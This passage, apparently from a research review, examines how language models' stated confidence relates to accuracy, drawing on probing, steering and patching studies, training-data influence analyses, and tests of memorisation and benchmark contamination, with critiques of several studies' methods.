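In the example, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is the whole of the response score.

The choice of target does not change the expected signed gap for single answers drawn at random, because such answers are right at the rate *μ*. It does change the gap if the system reports something other than a random draw. Suppose the question has two possible answers and the system takes a majority vote over five attempts. If each attempt is right 70% of the time, the vote is right about 84% of the time. A confidence of 70% then matches the model's success rate on single attempts, but it is underconfident by about 14 points for the answer that the user sees.

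Capability is the natural target for someone deciding whether to give a task to a model. *Blind Spots* (2026) uses it for command-line tasks. Each model read the instructions and estimated its probability of success five times before starting, and the researchers compared the average estimate with its success rate over repeated attempts. Yang and colleagues did the same for three models on seven sets of questions, with 100 attempts at each question. gpt-oss-20b predicted its success rate on competition mathematics very well, with a capability Brier score of 0.019. Qwen3-8B scored 0.467 on a set of hard factual questions, which is worse than the 0.311 expected from picking a confidence at random.

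Confidence scores that exactly match a model's success rate on each question can still be useless for choosing between answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and set each answer's confidence to the true success rate of its question. The ECE was 0.01 and the AUROC was 0.83, which both look excellent, even though right and wrong answers to the same question always had the same confidence. The AUROC was high only because easier questions had both more right answers and higher confidence.

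## What a model's stated confidence is based on

A model that writes "90% sure" could be reporting an internal assessment of its answer or imitating how people express certainty. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, takes the second view, arguing that language models learn how people voice confidence but not how accurate those people turn out to be.

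This view fits small models that give almost every answer near-maximum confidence, but it is a weaker fit for the newer models that Meyer and colleagues tested. On their trivia questions, the stated confidence of both DeepSeek and Sonnet separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs above 0.93. Agreement among repeated samples had AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790, and averaging the two measures did not reliably improve on stated confidence. DeepSeek also wrote 100 claims about the lives of 20 people and gave a confidence for each. Its mean confidence was 0.919 on the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.830 on the five that Wikipedia contradicted.

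These figures carry some information about correctness, but part of it could come from imitating human writing. People write less confidently about obscure subjects, and a model could copy that habit without assessing its own answer. Several teams have therefore examined the internal workings of models as they produce these figures.

### Confidence stored next to the answer

The best evidence for an internal assessment comes from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studied Gemma 3 27B. The researchers showed the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model had answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

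Gemma passes text through 62 layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, and these lists are the model's internal activity. The activity at a token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so researchers can test when confidence forms. In this prompt, a line break separates the answer from the request for confidence, so any confidence signal at the line break must have formed before the request appeared.

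The team first used steering, adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity. To get the pattern, they took the average activity at the line break for the 25 answers with the highest confidence and subtracted the average for the 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern could not simply reflect whether an answer was right. Adding it at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The same procedure at the next token had no effect.

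The second technique, patching, disrupts the model's processing and then restores it in one place. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, and the model's stated confidence fell to the phrase for lowest confidence. They then restored the original activity only at the line break, in a single layer. This recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the activity at the next token recovered none.

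Both results could arise if the line break merely held a summary of the answer. To test this, the team copied the line-break activity from one question into another. Copying from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised it. Copying between questions with similar confidence caused only the general disruption expected from any such change.

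Confidence also appeared earlier at the line break than at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the last token. Preventing the last token from drawing directly on the question and answer changed only about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Cutting the last token's direct connection to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings with a shorter prompt. It had no effect with the longer prompt, probably because the signal also travelled through the words of the instructions. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model gathers information from the answer, stores a confidence signal just after it, and retrieves the signal when the prompt asks for a rating. They regard this as the main route but not the only one.

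Six summaries of each answer's token probabilities, including their average and lowest value, together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Activity at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering and patching just before the answer, where the model selects its first word, did not change stated confidence. The model seems to evaluate the answer separately after producing it. Stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

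Most of these results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral, erasing the activity at the line break made no difference, apparently because the written reasoning carried the same signal. The experiments did not test the effect of prompting the model to sound sure or unsure.

### Evidence for imitation

If models imitate expressions of certainty, the sources of those expressions should be in their training data. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for these sources in the public training data of several models, mainly the OLMo family. Each model answered a question and then gave the probability that its answer was correct. The researchers then retrieved ten "content-related" training examples, which shared words with the question and answer, and ten "confidence-related"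 examples, which shared words with the request for a probability and the number given.

They then estimated how much each example influenced the model's response. For any text, one can compute the direction in which the model's internal representation of words would have to change to make that text more probable. If this direction is *g* for a training example and *h* for the exchange with the model, the estimated influence is their cosine similarity:

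$$\text{influence} = \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|\,\|h\|}$$

The value is 1 when the two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. A high value means that training on the example would make the model's response more likely.

Each question yields 100 pairs of one content-related and one confidence-related example. The measure that Xia and colleagues call content groundness compares how often each kind wins:

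$$\text{content groundness} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the content-related example has more influence}}{\text{pairs in which the confidence-related example has more influence}}$$

A value above 1 suggests that text about the subject shaped the response more than general text about confidence did. The score was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B, but only 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, where content-related examples had more influence in about 44% of the pairs. Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B may imitate expressions of certainty, and that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, but one larger model is too few to establish an effect of size.

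The scores also depend on how the influences are combined. Content-related examples had the higher average influence even in OLMo2-13B. The retrieval step matches only shared words, so it can miss a relevant example that uses different ones.

A more serious difficulty is that the score for OLMo2-13B barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75, when Xia and colleagues repeated the calculation without the number the model had stated. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. But it also means that the measure hardly responds to whether the model wrote 0.9 or 0.6, and a theory of overconfidence has to explain that difference. A model must also learn from some text how to answer a request for a probability, so influence from such text does not rule out an internal assessment that determines which number the model gives.

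Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for superficial influences in the reasoning that models write before they answer. They mainly measured confidence by adding "So, the answer is" to the end of the reasoning and taking the token probability of the option that the model chose, rather than by using the model's stated confidence. They tested seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions, then used regression to find which phrases of one to five words accompanied higher or lower confidence.

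Some phrases that accompanied high confidence look hesitant to a human reader, such as "options hmm" and "option wait" in the reasoning model R1 Qwen. Many phrases strongly linked to confidence had little or no link to accuracy. In several models, confidence was also linked to empty repetitions such as "option option" and "step step".

To test whether the phrases cause overconfidence, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five most strongly linked to high confidence. ECE fell in six of the seven models, for example from 0.415 to 0.334 in Nemotron. They report that telling the models to use those phrases made them more overconfident. But ECE also fell in five of the seven models under that instruction, so some of the improvement may come from any change to the prompt. In R1 Qwen3, avoiding the phrases lowered ECE by 0.032 while accuracy rose by 0.067, and the rise in accuracy could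 account for the whole improvement without any fall in confidence. The team also ran a test without such instructions, in which they made the phrases less probable as the models wrote. This lowered ECE in several models and mostly preserved accuracy, which is better evidence that the phrases help cause overconfidence.

The findings on underconfidence are harder to interpret. The phrases that accompanied low confidence in R1 Qwen included "really stuck", as one would expect, but also "consider", "subtract" and "km upstream". They did not include common human expressions of doubt, such as "um" and "I am unsure". Ozaki and colleagues treat the phrases as cues for underconfidence, which they define as low confidence in a correct answer. But their regression predicts the level of confidence, not its difference from accuracy. "Km upstream" probably marks a kind of maths problem that is hard for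 the model, so low confidence may be justified.

### Separate signals for accuracy and confidence

Even if stated confidence has an internal source, that source may contain little information about accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared the two directly in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

One study estimated each model's success rate on a question from 50 attempts. It then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal activity, to predict that rate from activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when a prompt told it not to solve the problem and asked how sure it was that it could.

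Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of internal activity. The two directions had a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer, so they were almost orthogonal (at right angles). On its own this is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost orthogonal. Miao and Ungar therefore identified ten directions for each signal. When they removed all ten accuracy directions, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. The two signals shared less than 9% of the variance that either probe explained.

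Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain the information needed for good calibration but don't use it when they state a number. To support this, they used the first probe's estimate to decide how far to steer stated confidence on each question. ECE on maths problems fell from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen.

The experiment shows that a probe trained on thousands of known outcomes can extract a useful forecast, but not that the model has formed a belief about its chances of success and then misreported it. The probe may instead detect features that make a problem hard, such as its topic, which the model represents for other reasons.

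Their steering direction also shows that confidence can depend strongly on tone. They obtained it by giving the models the same questions with different notes, such as one telling the model to assume it was probably wrong. Because only the notes differed within each comparison, the direction represents how sure the model sounds, not how hard the question is. Steering the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B along a direction obtained from the base version lowered its mean confidence from 87.8% to 11.4%.

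Miao and Ungar found that the relation between a model's accuracy and confidence was worse when one prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. They compared the model's average activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and on questions with high and low success rates. The cosine similarity between these two differences reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when the prompt asked for both. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem inflates confidence. However, their prompt asked for the confidence rating before the solution, so the written reasoning cannot have affected the rating. The request for a solution may still have changed how the model processed the prompt.

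### Confidence and the decision to commit

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) proposes that a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to stand by its answer more than the answer's accuracy. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered questions and stated their confidence. A later prompt let each model either commit to its answer, which a fictitious user would see, or replace it with "I don't know".

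The study measures how much better confidence predicts this decision than it predicts correctness:

$$\text{decision–truth gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Stated confidence had an average gap of +0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. The average gap for token probability was indistinguishable from zero.

A positive gap can arise even when confidence measures only the chance of being right. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 50 answers a confidence of 90% and another 50 a confidence of 60%, and commits only to the first group. Its confidence predicts whether it commits with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for predicting correctness is only 0.70, because five answers in the first group are wrong and 30 in the second are right, so the gap is 0.30.

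Kumaran recognised this problem and ran a further test on the four models without written reasoning. The test removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict, then measured how well the remainder predicted correctness and the decision. If the remainder were extra evidence about the truth, it should predict correctness. Its median AUROC was 0.49 for correctness, no better than chance, and 0.64 for the decision. When the test instead removed the part of token probability that stated confidence could predict, the remainder still predicted both, with median AUROCs of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for the decision.

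Reasoning models showed a similar gap, with a median of +0.16. But the probability of the final answer is a poor measure of their uncertainty, because they have already resolved much of it in their written reasoning. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven comparisons where both were available.

Gemma 4's internal activity showed the same separation. A probe at the position just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model was given the choice. A probe for correctness at the same position scored 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost orthogonal. At the end of the question, before any answer, the decision probe scored 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53, so most of the decision signal formed once the model had answered. Steering Gemma 4 along the part of the confidence direction unrelated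 to token probability changed how often it answered "I don't know".

This has two possible explanations. The model may have a tendency to commit to an answer that is separate from any estimate of correctness, as Kumaran's term "commit-readiness" suggests. Or it may estimate correctness from misleading cues and act on that estimate, which would also predict the decision without predicting the truth. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and Kumaran accepts that a signal can count as confidence even when it is poorly calibrated. Stated confidence still predicts correctness better than chance, and every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

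### Which of these claims can be true together

The swapping experiments rule out the simplest form of imitation, in which a model writes a customary number regardless of its answer. The model could still be imitating in a subtler way, if the stored signal is a prediction of how sure a human writer would sound. The steering results in Gemma 4 are evidence against this, because the signal affects whether the model commits to an answer as well as how it words its confidence.

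Stated confidence also probably doesn't reflect the best information a model has about its accuracy. In Gemma 3, token probability predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence did, and Miao and Ungar used a probe to find useful information that the smaller models' stated confidence barely reflected.

The more modest claims are compatible. A model can form a signal after its answer, use it both to state a confidence and to decide whether to commit to the answer, and still have learned from human text which words express it. The signal can be separate from token probability and still predict correctness less well. A model can also represent accuracy and confidence in different directions at the same position, so Miao and Ungar's finding that the two are orthogonal does not contradict Kumaran and colleagues' finding that the model stores confidence.

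However, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones too well in DeepSeek and Sonnet for it to be completely independent of accuracy in all models. Miao and Ungar studied smaller models, which gave a forecast without having an answer to judge. The two probing studies also differ on how well a model's activity before it answers predicts its accuracy. Miao and Ungar predicted success rates well from this activity, while Kumaran's probe for correctness was close to chance. This may be partly because Miao and Ungar predicted the success rate over many attempts, which depends heavily on the difficulty of the question, while Kumaran predicted whether one particular answer was right.

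An internal signal can even be stronger for a wrong answer than for the right one. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly and replaced each wrong answer with the correct one, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. In some cases the models' confidence fell sharply. The researchers selected these cases and traced the excess confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing the connections among these components eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high confidence scores over low ones. In Qwen2.5 3B, eight of the ten most important components were the same on all three question sets, so the mechanism does not seem specific to one subject. Because the study analysed only the selected cases, it explains how such errors arise but not how common they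 are.

Models can also have internal features for uncertainty that are too weak to affect what they write. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) identified 20 such features in Qwen3-4B and amplified them in cases where the model had expressed certainty but should have expressed doubt. Multiplying their strength by 2.5 corrected about 94% of these outputs. Because the test included only cases that called for doubt, it shows that the features can control the wording, but not that they are normally active when the model is likely to be wrong.

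It is still unclear which cues contribute to the confidence signal. Kumaran suggests that they may include fluency, ease of generation and the strength of a match with known patterns. Familiarity with a question could raise confidence through these cues without making the answer more likely to be right, and training that rewards a model for sounding sure could raise it further.

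## Memorised answers and confidence

Memorisation is one suspected cause of overconfidence. A model may repeat an answer from its training data with high confidence when a question resembles the training text, even if a changed detail makes that answer wrong. Memorisation could also cause underconfidence if a model is less confident in a correct answer only because the question's wording is unfamiliar.

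### What counts as memorisation

Researchers use "memorisation" for several different things. The narrowest is verbatim recall, where a model reproduces a training text word for word. A matching passage does not prove recall, because a model can also produce common phrases by ordinary prediction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) compared passages from the training data with similar passages from outside it. The output matched 7.54% of the training passages, but also 1.84% of the outside passages, which could not have been memorised.

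Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions in the training data. It can affect even a model that cannot recite the questions, because the model may have learned only which answer goes with each question.

A model can apply a learned template, the usual solution to a familiar type of problem, to a question it has never seen. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tests for this with 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, mostly at elementary school level. The second problem in each pair has a small but crucial change in its conditions. Leading models often gave the usual solution to the changed problem.

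Ordinary knowledge also comes from training data. A model that has memorised that Paris is the capital of France can justifiably give that answer with high confidence. Zhang and Emami (2026) point out in *Memory Dial* that users can also need exact recall, for example of legal clauses or dosage instructions.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes two tests for telling recall from reasoning. The first edits a question so that its meaning changes. A model that reasons should then change its answer, but a model that recalls may repeat the old one. The second paraphrases the question without changing its meaning, which may make a model fail if it relies on recall but should not if it reasons.

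### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument that memorisation causes overconfidence has two premises: familiar wording raises a model's confidence, and the model recalls a memorised answer even when details of the question have changed. If both are true, the model will give the old answer to a slightly altered version of a familiar question, and its confidence will stay high while its accuracy falls.

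In an invented example, a model has 95% confidence in its answer to every question with familiar wording. Its recalled answers are right on 97% of unaltered questions and on 10% of altered ones, where the change happens not to matter. If *s* is the share of altered questions in a test, then

$$\text{signed gap} = 0.95 - \bigl[0.97\,(1-s) + 0.10\,s\bigr] = 0.87\,s - 0.02$$

With no questions altered, the model is underconfident by 2 points. With one in ten altered, accuracy is 88.3% and the model is overconfident by 6.7 points. With half altered, accuracy is 53.5% and the model is overconfident by 41.5 points. With about 2.3% altered, average confidence equals accuracy, so the model looks well calibrated even though it is overconfident by 85 points on the altered questions. Only a check of group-wise calibration would reveal this overconfidence.

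Rewording a question can cause the reverse problem, underconfidence. Suppose a paraphrase keeps a question's meaning and the model still answers correctly 97% of the time, but the unfamiliar wording lowers its confidence to 80%.

| Version of the question | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 97% | −2 points |
| One detail altered | 95% | 10% | +85 points |
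| Reworded with the same meaning | 80% | 97% | −17 points |

Here confidence drops by 15 points when the wording changes, yet the model was not overconfident on the original. We therefore cannot tell from a drop in confidence alone which version of the question had the wrong confidence. That requires measuring both confidence and accuracy on each version, and most research on memorisation measures only one.

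### Familiar wording and confidence

The best evidence for the first premise comes from *PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024), a method for detecting contamination. Zhang, Lin and Wan assume that a model is more confident on questions it has been trained on. Another model paraphrases each question in a benchmark. The model under test then answers both the original and the paraphrase, and its P(True) for each answer serves as its confidence.

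For each question, PaCoST subtracts the confidence on the paraphrase from the confidence on the original. It then applies a paired *t*-test to the *n* differences:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean difference and *s_d* is its standard deviation across questions. If confidence on the originals is significantly higher, with a *p*-value below 0.05, the method reports suspected contamination.

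To check the method, Zhang and colleagues deliberately contaminated two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, by training them on the answers to 1,000 biology questions from a newly released dataset. Afterwards both models were significantly more confident on the original wording of those questions than on paraphrases (*p* = 0.00000006 and 0.0002). They showed no significant difference on 400 questions from the same dataset that they had not been trained on (*p* = 0.92 and 0.75). Before the extra training, neither model showed a significant difference on either set.

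This is good evidence that training on a question can raise a model's confidence when it sees the same wording again, but it doesn't show overconfidence. PaCoST does not compare confidence with accuracy, and the extra training presumably raised accuracy too. If both rise by ten points, the difference between them stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the test to ten public models and six popular benchmarks. It gave a significant result in 24 of the 60 combinations, where chance alone would produce about three. The test flagged every benchmark for at least two models, and only one model had no significant results.

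A *p*-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference, so these results do not show how much familiar wording affects confidence. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the size of the difference for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. The model's average confidence was 0.0118 (about 1.2 percentage points) higher on the original questions than on paraphrases.

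Their results also show that PaCoST can produce false positives. Liu and colleagues built 5,900 new questions in the style of MMBench, using AI models released after Qwen2.5-VL, so Qwen2.5-VL could not have memorised them. It was still more confident on the original wording than on paraphrases, by 0.0060. This difference was significant too, so the new questions would count as contaminated under the usual rule. The difference may arise because paraphrases are a little less clear than the questions they replace.

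If the same side effect is present in MMBench itself, familiarity accounts for only about 0.6 points of confidence there. That is an average over thousands of questions, so the effect could be larger on a few memorised ones. The average is still far smaller than the 22 to 59 points of overconfidence that Sun and colleagues found on their newly generated questions. Liu and colleagues treat the measure as a proxy and use it only to compare the two sets.

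### Changed details

The second premise has stronger support. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and on lookalikes, which are phrased like riddles but have no trick, so the literal answer is correct. The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the lookalikes. They treated about half of the lookalikes as if they had a trick. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to literal reasoning on a large majority of them.

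Models that could recite more of the riddles nearly word for word also solved more of the genuine ones (rank correlation 0.88), which suggests that they retrieved some answers from memory. A learned template explains the errors on the lookalikes better than recall of a particular answer does, because the riddle format alone seems to have triggered a search for a trick.

Language models make similar errors in medicine. In psychology, the Einstellung effect is the tendency to stick to a familiar method when a problem calls for a different one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found this effect in models that answered medical questions designed to depart from the usual textbook patterns.

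*MedEinst* (2026) examined how DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B went wrong when one piece of evidence should have changed the diagnosis. In some cases, the model left the evidence out of its written reasoning. In others, it mentioned the evidence but invented a medical mechanism to make it fit the wrong diagnosis, a failure that the study associates with advanced models such as GPT-5. Both failures would help to keep confidence high, because the evidence against the answer is either missing from the reasoning or explained away. But these findings are about answers and reasoning, and a direct test of the argument would also need to record confidence.

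### Accuracy on reworded questions

Several studies have looked for memorisation by rewording public tests, usually MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on original and reworded questions. The study left the answer options unchanged, so a preference for certain option positions cannot explain any difference in results between the two versions.

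Accuracy fell by 2.15% on average with one set of rewordings, written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study's headline figure of 2.75% covers only the models with a statistically significant change. Larger and more accurate models tended to lose more accuracy. Cohen-Inger and colleagues suggest that these models depend more on the exact phrasing of the benchmark, though a model that scores poorly also has less accuracy to lose.

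The study did not measure confidence, but its results indicate how much overconfidence this kind of familiarity could cause. If rewording left confidence unchanged, a drop of this size would add only about two points to the signed gap. Memorised wording could still matter a lot on particular questions, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points or more across a whole test of this kind.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) audited six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, for contamination and found larger drops in accuracy. They first searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged the 13.8% for which the results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. A question's presence on the web makes contamination possible but does not prove that a particular model was trained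 on it.

GPT-4o then rewrote 100 other MMLU questions in two ways. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on paraphrases, and 54.5% on versions that described key terms indirectly instead of naming them. These figures are rough. GPT-4o's own accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases it had written. In a breakdown by subject, the drop for indirect wording is also 11.5 points instead of 7.0, because the accuracy listed there for the original questions is higher. Indirect wording may make a question harder as well as less familiar.

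The audit found signs of memorisation in 72.5% of questions. Reddy M and Karmakar hid either a wrong answer option or one word of the question and asked the models to fill the gap. They compared the success rate with blind guessing, but a fluent reader can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Without a control group of new questions, like the unseen passages in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, nobody can tell how much of the 72.5% reflects memory.

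Memorising a question does not always help a model answer it. In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave three 7-billion-parameter models the text of MMLU questions without the options, and counted a question as memorised if the model could reproduce the options exactly. By this measure, each model had memorised between 909 and 982 questions, about 7% of the test. Accuracy on these questions was on average 47.2% lower than on the rest, although few of them belong to MMLU-Pro, a harder selection from the benchmark.

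They interpret this to mean that a model can learn the text of a question by rote without learning what it needs to answer it. The definition of "memorised" may also have contributed to the finding. MMLU has 895 questions on moral scenarios, which all offer the same four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong". The prompts included five worked examples. If these came from the same subject, a model could have copied the options from them without remembering the question. The finding is still a reason to be careful with the 97% in the invented example, since a model can be familiar with a question without knowing its answer.

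### Kale and Nadadur's test of self-knowledge

*Mirage of Mastery* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) makes the most direct claim that memorisation inflates models' confidence in their own abilities. A later conference version (Kale, 2026) draws the same conclusion. The study tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Each model first wrote tasks with instructions, data and equations. The prompt asked for difficult but feasible tasks, "just the right side of your feasibility boundary". A second prompt asked the model whether it could do each task, and only those it answered yes to went forward. This produced 34 tasks per model in each of science, technology, engineering and medicine.

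Gemini 1.5 Flash then replaced key terms in each task with related ones and adapted the data and equations to match. Next, Google Translate put the instructions into German, Spanish or French. Finally, a program changed every number in the data by about 15% and reordered any list whose order did not matter. Each model received three altered versions of each task, 408 in total. For each version, the model had to either judge it feasible and give a brief solution, or judge it infeasible and explain why.

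The main measure, called MIRAGE, is the share of altered versions that the model judged infeasible, averaged over the *m* original tasks:

$$\text{MIRAGE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\text{altered versions of task } i \text{ judged infeasible}}{3}$$

| Model | Science | Technology | Engineering | Medicine | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 82% | 66% | 84% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 88% | 64% | 79% | 79% |
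| Mistral Large | 96% | 42% | 55% | 40% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 31% | 37% | 42% | 46% |

The models therefore reversed their judgement in 46% to 79% of cases. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had based their original judgements on memorised problems and solutions, which made them overestimate their ability to reason. They suggest that reversal rates are highest in science and medicine because those fields have the most standardised terms and problems. However, DeepSeek-V3 had its highest rate in technology, and Mistral Large had its lowest in medicine.

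The study's second measure, SKEW, is the share of pairs among the four versions of a task (the original and three altered ones) that received different judgements. Some of the published SKEW scores cannot be right. Claude's overall score is 0.32, but its scores in the four fields range from 0.36 to 0.48, and an average cannot be lower than all the scores it is based on. Mistral's score in science is 0.34, but its reversal rate of 96% requires a score of at least 0.48, because three of the six pairs disagree when the model rejects all three altered versions of a task. The MIRAGE scores have no such inconsistency.

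Even if the MIRAGE scores are correct, they do not establish overconfidence. Kale and Nadadur asked for solutions to the altered tasks but never marked them, and they did not ask for solutions to the originals at all. Without measuring accuracy, they could not tell whether a model's confidence was too high or too low. A model that could solve both versions was right about the original and underconfident about the altered one, while a model that could solve neither was overconfident about the original and right about the altered one.

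The study also lacks a control for ordinary inconsistency. It does not report how the models judged the unaltered tasks a second time with the final prompt, which differs from the earlier ones and also asks for a solution. This matters because the tasks were meant to be borderline. Suppose a model calls each of its borderline tasks feasible 60% of the time, at random. The study includes only tasks that the model first judged feasible, so about 40% of its later judgements would be reversals even without memorisation or any change to the task.

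The changes may also have made some tasks harder or impossible. Altering every number by about 15% could leave probabilities that no longer add up to 1, and "infeasible" would then be the correct judgement. Kale and Nadadur checked only 10% of the altered tasks by hand. They also applied the three kinds of change together, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of new wording, new numbers and a new language.

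Language alone can affect calibration. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) looked at answers that GPT-4o had worded with strong certainty. About 11% of these were wrong in English, the lowest rate of any language tested, and 18% were wrong in Mandarin. This is the opposite of the caution that the models in *Mirage of Mastery* showed after translation, but it also means that translating a question can change more than its wording.

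The reversals also fit poorly with the last step of the memorisation argument, which requires confidence to stay high when a familiar task changes. In this study, it often fell sharply. At most, the results support the first premise, that familiar material raises confidence, and only if the original tasks resembled the training data, which Kale and Nadadur did not check.

### Increasing memorisation by design

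A more direct approach is to make a model memorise more and measure its calibration. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions, and compared the model after three passes through the data with the model after ten. On GSM8K, a separate test of school maths, the two versions were almost equally accurate, at 75.6% and 76.4%, but the one trained for longer was less well calibrated.

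When Ruan and colleagues added a harmless opening sentence, such as one about solving the problem step by step, the longer-trained model's average accuracy fell by 4 points, compared with 1.5 points for the other version. Its repeated answers also varied less, which would make it look more confident if confidence were measured by agreement among samples. Poorer calibration is not necessarily overconfidence, and seven more passes through the data may do more to a model than increase memorisation. Still, this is the best evidence here that heavy memorisation can harm calibration on new questions while accuracy stays the same.

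Zhang and Emami, by contrast, increased memorisation without making calibration worse. They trained six small and medium-sized models with a mixture of two objectives:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{standard}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{sharpened}}$$

The standard objective rewards a high probability for each word of the training text. The sharpened objective does the same after dividing the model's logits by 0.1, which exaggerates the differences between them. The training data included 50 test questions, with their answers, from each of five benchmarks. As *α* increased, accuracy on these questions rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while accuracy on 950 unseen questions per benchmark hardly changed. ECE on ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, did not get worse.

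The objective may partly explain this result. Suppose a model is choosing between two words and the right one has a logit 0.5 higher. Its ordinary probability is 62%, but the division raises the difference to 5 and the probability to 99.3%. The sharpened objective is almost satisfied, although the model's real confidence is modest. Zhang and Emami may therefore have found a way to strengthen recall without the high token probabilities that ordinary training produces.

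Learning new facts can disturb a model's confidence in either direction. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether they could answer each question correctly and used the relative probability of "yes" as their confidence. When they then trained the models on facts, accuracy rose in all seven, by 2 to 12 points, but in six of them confidence became worse at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while AUROC, which measures this separation, fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance.

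After this training, some models more often predicted failure on questions they would have got right, while larger Qwen models more often predicted success on questions they then got wrong. In a separate trivia experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the questions it had trained on rose from 68% to 87%, but its AUROC on them fell from 0.702 to 0.458. If memorising an answer reliably raised confidence in it, the model should have been more confident on the questions it had learned to answer than on those it still got wrong. Fu and colleagues conclude that a model's knowledge can change without a matching change in its assessment of that knowledge.

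### Errors on questions that no model has seen

Models can also be overconfident on questions that are not in their training data. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and kept them private. Each had a second version with an added passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times, with and without a request for an explanation.

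The added passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, from about 59%. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be chance. The wrong answers usually came with a complete explanation, and the final answer followed from the stated reasoning 85% of the time, compared with 86% without the passage.

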